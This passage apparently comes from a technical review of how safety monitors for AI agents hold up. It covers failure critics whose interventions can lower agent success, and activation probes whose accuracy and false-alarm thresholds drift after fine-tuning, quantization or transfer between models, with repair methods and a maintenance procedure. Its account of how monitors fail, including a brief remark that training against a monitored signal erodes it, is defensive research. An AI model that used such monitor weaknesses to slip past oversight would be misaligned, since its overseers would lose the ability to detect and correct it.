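Comparing cases in pairs can also miss a conflict. Suppose that three requests look identical to the controller. Asking or assisting is best for the first, asking or declining for the second, and declining or assisting for the third. Any two of the requests share a best action, but no action is best for all three. Li and Shen constructed this example, and the one natural candidate they found did not hold up when they tested it again.

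### How accurate detection can do harm

A controller with a good signal still needs an action that helps. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model as a critic to predict from an agent's steps whether the agent would fail its task. The critic's AUROC on new tasks was 0.94. It reads text rather than activations, but the same problem applies to any detector.

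When the critic gave a probability of failure above 60%, the software either undid the agent's latest action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning. Each intervention had two versions, one with the critic's probabilities adjusted and one without. The table shows success rates without intervention and with the best of these four variants. HotPotQA contains questions that require several facts, GAIA contains tasks for a general assistant, and ALFWorld simulates household chores.

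| Agent | HotPotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 54.7% | 18.9% → 14.5% | 5.8% → 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 70.3% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 14.7% → 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 38.5% | 46.7% → 16.7% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

Interventions never improved results on HotPotQA or GAIA, and they severely hurt MiniMax's performance. The critic was somewhat less accurate for MiniMax (AUROC 0.90) than for Qwen (0.98), but interventions did not improve Qwen's results on these benchmarks either.

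The effect depends on three rates. Let p be the share of tasks that fail without intervention, r the share of those failures that the system with interventions turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it turns into failures:

change in success = p × r − (1 − p) × d

Intervening on flagged tasks helps only if p is greater than d/(r + d), where p is the share of flagged tasks that would otherwise fail, r is the share of those failures that intervening rescues, and d is the share of flagged successes that it ruins. Suppose an agent succeeds at 70 of 100 tasks without intervention, and a critic flags all 30 failures but only 7 of the successes. If r is 10% and d is 60%, intervening rescues 3 tasks and ruins about 4. Although the critic is accurate, the result is worse because the agent rarely makes good use of a correction.

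The critic's training may be part of the problem. Every step was labeled with the task's final outcome, so the critic could learn that a task was too hard without learning that the latest action was wrong. Undoing a sensible action because the task is hard would be unlikely to help.

On HotPotQA, all the harm the researchers traced came from interventions at the first two steps, in attempts where the agent would otherwise have succeeded immediately. Undoing a correct first answer often made the agent abandon it and start an unnecessary search, which triggered more interventions until the agent reached its limit of three.

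More accurate failure detection could not have made intervention much more effective. For Qwen on HotPotQA, success was 49% with random interventions at the critic's rate, 51% with the critic in the same test, and 57% without intervention. Even a perfect critic, intervening only in attempts that would otherwise fail, would have raised success by just 4 to 8 percentage points across the three agents. Running each task twice and always choosing the better result would have added 7 to 11 points.

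Gao cites this experiment and treats an alarm's accuracy as insufficient evidence that intervening helps. Safety controllers have an advantage over the critic's interventions because blocking a harmful action can prevent the harm even if the agent never completes its task, whereas steering or retrying works only if the model responds well. The same calculation applies once an operator decides how much each outcome matters, and intervening is worthwhile if the harm it prevents outweighs the useful work it disrupts.

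Vasudev and colleagues recommend a trial of 50 to 100 tasks, run with and without interventions. In their ALFWorld trial, 89% of Qwen's attempts failed without intervention, r was about 12% and d was about 56%. At those rates, interventions should help when more than 82% of attempts fail, and they did help in this trial. But when 89% of attempts fail, a run of 50 tasks includes only five or six successes, so the estimate of d is uncertain. For a safety controller, a trial on ordinary traffic includes plenty of harmless tasks that the controller might disrupt but few harmful ones, so operators need simulated attacks to measure how much harm the controller prevents.

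## Keeping a monitor valid when the model changes

Unlike a text monitor, a probe is tied to one version of one model, because its weights are defined in that version's activation space. After an update, the same text can produce different activations at the same layer, and the old weights may no longer detect the same property.

### How an update changes a probe's scores

Suppose a probe scores an activation as twice its first coordinate plus its second and flags any score above 2.5. A harmful text has the activation (2, 1) and a harmless one has (1, −2). The table shows how three simple changes to the model's activations affect the scores.

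| Change to every activation | Harmful score | Harmless score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | Correct |
| Shift by (1, 1) | 8 | 3 | False alarm |
| Shrink to 40% | 2 | 0 | Missed harm |
| Rotate by 90° | 0 | 5 | Both wrong |

After the shift or the shrinking, the harmful text still scores higher than the harmless text, so AUROC stays at 1 and a new threshold solves the problem. The rotation makes the ranking wrong, which no threshold can fix. Real updates mix all three changes and affect some texts more than others.

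### Twelve updates to two models

Duan measured how often ordinary updates to Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B damage the ranking. For each of four tasks, Duan trained five probes at each of six layers, then froze them. The tasks were detecting harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations, and unsafe requests in XSTest, which pairs unsafe requests with safe ones that use the same alarming words.

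Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantization. Six used LoRA to train the model on general instructions, on refusals or on removing personal information, with the added weights either kept separate or merged into the model. The last used QLoRA to train a refusal adapter on an already quantized model. Some quantized versions existed only for Qwen, so 2,520 tests remained.

| Update | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
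|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, all forms | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, kept separate | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Merging made almost no difference, and nearly the same probes failed either way. The damage therefore comes from the new weights and not from how the software applies them. The monitors differed much more:

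| Monitor | Median AUROC before | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 | Median change in detection at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | 57.1% | 28.4% | −6.7 points |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | 35.9% | 4.3% | −10.0 points |
| High stakes | 0.983 | 21.0% | 4.0% | −11.7 points |
| Unsafe requests (XSTest) | 0.993 | 7.9% | 0% | −3.3 points |

These rates include quantization, which caused only 16 of the 768 large drops. After fine-tuning alone, at least 82% of the tests for personal information had a large drop. Two of the seven fine-tuned versions had been trained to remove such information, which may have contributed, but the other versions also had large drops. The high-stakes prompts came from synthetic templates, and probes for the same task share most of their data, so the percentages describe these two models better than they predict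 the rates for other models.

Duan also trained a predictor to test whether an operator could tell in advance which probes would fail. It used only information available before testing the updated model, such as the type of update, the layer and the probe's original accuracy. For types of update missing from its training data, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual changes in AUROC (1 would be a perfect ordering), compared with 0.58 for the best table of past averages. For a model missing from its training data, it had little advantage, at 0.67 against 0.64. The predictor needs no labels from the new model, but training it requires measurements of how earlier updates affected probes. It is useful for deciding which probes to check first, but it can't replace checking them.

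### Repairing the ranking without labels

When a probe trained before a model update misses information, that information is usually still in the new activations. Duan trained new probes on the updated model's activations, and these probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance.

A cheaper repair keeps the old probe and translates the new activations for it. The operator runs the same unlabelled prompts through both versions of the model and fits a matrix A that turns each new activation h′ into an approximation of the old one. The old weights w then score the result:

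score = w·(Ah′) = (Aᵀw)·h′

The right-hand side shows that the operator can compute Aᵀw once and use it as an ordinary probe, so the repair adds no computation per token. The repair requires the old model's activations for those prompts, so the operator should save them before retiring the model.

In 216 further tests, 105 probes needed no repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. A probe counted as repaired if it regained at least half of the AUROC it had lost. This standard is lenient, but recovery was often nearly complete. The probes for personal information had lost 0.13 to 0.15, and the best realignment restored them to 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update.

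### When only the threshold has moved

A probe's AUROC can stay stable after a model update even as its false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold rises sharply. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then measured the false-alarm rate after public model updates in two rounds of nine comparisons. In the first round, the rate at least doubled in eight comparisons. In the second, it at least doubled in two and fell by half or more in one. The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%.

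AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in any of these comparisons, and Duan's criteria would have flagged none of them. The two rounds differed in both the kind of update and the prompt format, so the results don't show which difference made the first round worse.

A small shift in scores can have a large effect on the false positive rate because few harmless prompts normally reach the threshold. Suppose harmless scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless prompts. If an update adds 1 to every score, the same threshold flags 9.2% of them. If it multiplies every score by 1.5, the threshold flags about 6%. In both cases, harmful prompts outscore harmless ones as often as before.

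The mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores explained most of the change in the false-alarm rate that Shire and Kim observed. They accounted for the change to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of 63 tests, and in 77% of the 22 tests in which the rate had actually changed. An operator can therefore estimate the new rate by running stored harmless prompts through the updated model. Across the layers tested in the first round, this estimate identified 92% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved, compared with 2% for a rule based on AUROC. It also correctly ruled out such a change in 90% of the other cases.

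Resetting the threshold on the same stored prompts also fixed the problem. In the first round, it brought the average false-alarm rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target, with no new labels. Realignment often failed to correct the rate. With one common type of matrix, the rate was still off by more than a factor of 1.5 in every test, and with a pure rotation, in about half of them. An operator who realigns a probe therefore still has to reset its threshold afterwards.

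### Why the angle of rotation is a poor guide

How far an update rotates a probe's direction can be a poor guide to whether the old probe still works. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested this on four base models, which have learned only to continue text. Each has two successors, a chat model and a reasoning model, the latter fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The difference-of-means direction for unsafe requests rotated by 17° to 35°, yet the old probe's AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

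A probe's score depends only on the part of an activation that lies along the probe's weights. The separation along the old weights can therefore remain nearly intact when the unsafe direction turns partly toward coordinates in which the activations hardly vary across prompts. If the safe and unsafe activations formed round clouds of equal size, a rotation by an angle θ would leave a share cos θ of the separation, or 87% for 30°. On the reasoning models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, which is more than cos θ in all four families.

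The thresholds were less stable. At their default setting, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests in the base models, and 38% to 68% in the reasoning models.

Tsatsos's results look more reassuring than Duan's, but they come from XSTest, the task on which Duan's probes held up best. Tsatsos's results provide little evidence about a probe for personal information.

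### Describing activations by their angles to examples

A developer can also build a probe that doesn't use the model's coordinates directly. Relative representations describe an activation by its similarity to the activations of a fixed set of example texts, called anchors. In Bakker and Louizos (2026), *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, the measure of similarity is an angle:

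angle(u, v) = arccos[ u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) ]

r(x) = [ angle(h(x), h(a₁)), …, angle(h(x), h(aₖ)) ]

Here h(x) is the activation for a text x, ‖u‖ is the length of u, and a₁ to aₖ are the anchors. The probe takes the k angles as input.

Suppose two anchors in the earlier example have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating the space by 90° moves them to (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and moves the harmful and harmless texts to (−1, 2) and (2, 1).

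| Text | Ordinary probe's score | Angle to first anchor | Angle to second anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, before | 5 | 26.6° | 63.4° |
| Harmful, after | 0 | 26.6° | 63.4° |
| Harmless, before | 0 | 63.4° | 153.4° |
| Harmless, after | 5 | 63.4° | 153.4° |

The ordinary probe now gets both texts wrong. A probe that flags texts within 45° of the first anchor gets both right, before and after the change. Multiplying every activation by the same positive number also leaves the angles unchanged, but shifting them all changes the angles. For example, adding (1, 1) to all four vectors reduces the harmful text's angle to the first anchor from 26.6° to 7.1°.

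Bakker and Louizos join the activations from all layers into one long vector before measuring the angles. The result always has k numbers, so a probe can move between models with different widths and depths without anyone having to work out which layers correspond.

### Moving a probe to another model

For trivia and safety, the researchers used six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. For mathematics, they used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B, OLMo-3-7B and Gemma-3-12B. They treated each model in turn as the new one and tested a probe on it that had been trained on one of the others, without changing the probe. They chose which probe to transfer by testing the candidates on the remaining models, without using any labels from the new one.

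Just before the model answered a two-choice question, the trivia probes predicted which answer was correct. The safety probes read the model's response and predicted whether a separate safety classifier would call it unsafe. The mathematics probes predicted, after 128 tokens, whether a solution would be correct. The table compares AUROCs for the transferred probes with those for probes trained from scratch on the new model.

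| Task and dataset | Fresh ordinary probe | Fresh anchored probe | Transferred anchored probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, TruthfulQA | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| Trivia, MMLU | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Trivia, SciQ | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| Safety, BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Safety, ToxicChat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Mathematics, MATH-500 | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |

Ordinary probes don't transfer this way even when the dimensions match. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same width and depth, but ordinary safety probes moved between them averaged 0.497, which is chance level.

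Some of the best results concern properties that don't depend on the model. The correct answer to a trivia question is the same for every model, and a hard mathematics problem tends to be hard for all of them. Bulut's work on problem difficulty suggests that a probe could score well on mathematics just by recognising hard problems. The safety test is more demanding because each model writes its own responses. The transferred probes lost more performance on it.

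Transfer also failed on some models outside the original groups. On GPT-OSS-20B, the transferred mathematics probe scored 0.524, while a probe trained on that model scored 0.787. The corresponding safety scores were 0.575 and 0.669, although the first is very uncertain because the newer models gave few unsafe responses. Trivia probes still worked well. Unlike the other models, GPT-OSS sends each token through only part of its network, but the experiment can't show whether this caused the failures.

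For the method to work, both models must process the same anchors in the same order, and the developer must measure the angles the same way at corresponding points in the text. The models must also arrange the relevant examples similarly around the anchors, though the similarity can be fairly rough. When the researchers hid which anchor was which and recovered only 21% of the matches, the probes kept more than 90% of their AUROC. The anchors also need to resemble the texts being monitored.

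The new model apparently also has to be competent at the task. A trivia probe trained on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 0.948 on one with 70 billion, close to the 0.960 of a probe trained on the larger model. A probe trained on the larger model scored near chance on the smaller one. The low TruthfulQA average comes mostly from Llama-3.2-3B, the model that answered those questions least accurately.

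Bakker and Louizos also tried anchored probes on updates like Duan's, using XSTest. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on refusals lowered AUROC by 0.048 to 0.081 for ordinary probes and by 0.001 to 0.012 for anchored probes. For Qwen2.5-3B, AUROC fell by 0.080 to 0.098 for ordinary probes and by 0.033 to 0.042 for anchored probes. So XSTest probes can get worse after an update, despite Tsatsos's results.

Combining layers may have contributed at least as much to this improvement as using angles. The anchored probes combined six layers, while the figures for ordinary probes are averages over single-layer probes. Anchored probes that read only one layer did worse than ordinary ones on the 7-billion-parameter model. The best results also came from keeping the old model's anchor activations, whereas the rotation example works only if the anchors rotate with the other activations.

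### Transfer or retraining

A simpler method does better at moving probes between models. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, ran 600 unlabelled sentences through both models and found the rotation R that best matches the two sets of activations:

minimise Σᵢ ‖Raᵢ − bᵢ‖²

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the old and new models' activations for sentence i, after subtracting each model's average activation. The new probe's weights are Rw. Across 30 pairings of six models, this method beat Bakker and Louizos's by 0.11 AUROC for logistic regression probes and 0.19 for difference-of-means probes.

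More flexible maps matched the sentences more closely but transferred the probes less well. They shrank directions that vary little in neutral text, and probes use some of those directions. Difference-of-means probes also transferred better than logistic regression probes, for example 0.97 versus 0.91 on XSTest.

Transfer was weaker when the correct label depended on the model's own behaviour. For sycophancy probes, which predict whether the model will change its answer to agree with the user, AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.62 with logistic regression and from 0.78 to 0.71 with the difference of means. Two models may give in to the user on different prompts, so even a perfect translation of the old probe would make mistakes. A transferred direction may also be unsuitable for steering. Alpman and Altun limited their method to reading activations after early attempts to write rotated states or weights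 back into the model failed their criteria.

The strongest argument against transfer is that retraining needs little data. A transferred difference-of-means probe did only as well as a fresh probe trained on at most 4 labelled examples for XSTest, 21 for TruthfulQA and 57 for mathematics. Alpman and Altun therefore usually prefer retraining if the original labelled texts still exist. Labels for a property of the text, such as whether a request is harmful, remain valid for the new model, so the operator only has to run the texts through it. If the probe detects a property of the model's behaviour, someone has to label the new model's responses. Transfer makes most sense when the operator has lost the texts or is not allowed to share them.

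Training a model against a monitored signal can make that signal less reliable, so Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) calls for using oversight very carefully, if at all, during training.

### A maintenance procedure

1. **Keep a fixed test set.** It should contain labelled harmful and harmless texts for every behaviour the monitor covers, and a larger set of harmless texts from ordinary traffic. Save the current model's activations for these texts in case realignment becomes necessary. At a 1% false-alarm rate, 100 harmless texts produce about one alarm, too few to notice a doubling, while 1,000 produce about ten.
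2. **Test after every update, before release.** Run the test set through the new model and measure AUROC, false alarms and misses at the current threshold. Fine-tuning calls for a full check. Quantization carries less risk to the ranking, so a smaller check may be enough, but it should still include the false-alarm rate.
3. **Recalibrate first.** If AUROC has held up but the false-alarm rate has moved, reset the threshold on harmless texts from current traffic, with enough independent cases to certify the budget. When Alpman and Altun instead set a 5% threshold on harmless prompts from another collection, it flagged 31% of XSTest's safe prompts, and 27% even with a probe trained on the new model.
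4. **Retrain if the ranking has degraded.** Decide beforehand how large a drop in AUROC is acceptable. If the drop is larger, train a new probe on the stored texts, with fresh labels where they depend on the model's behaviour. If the texts are no longer available, realign the old probe.
5. **Set a new threshold for the new or realigned probe, and test it on cases that played no part in the repair.** A controller that steers also needs a new trial of its interventions, because the later layers may respond differently to the same push.
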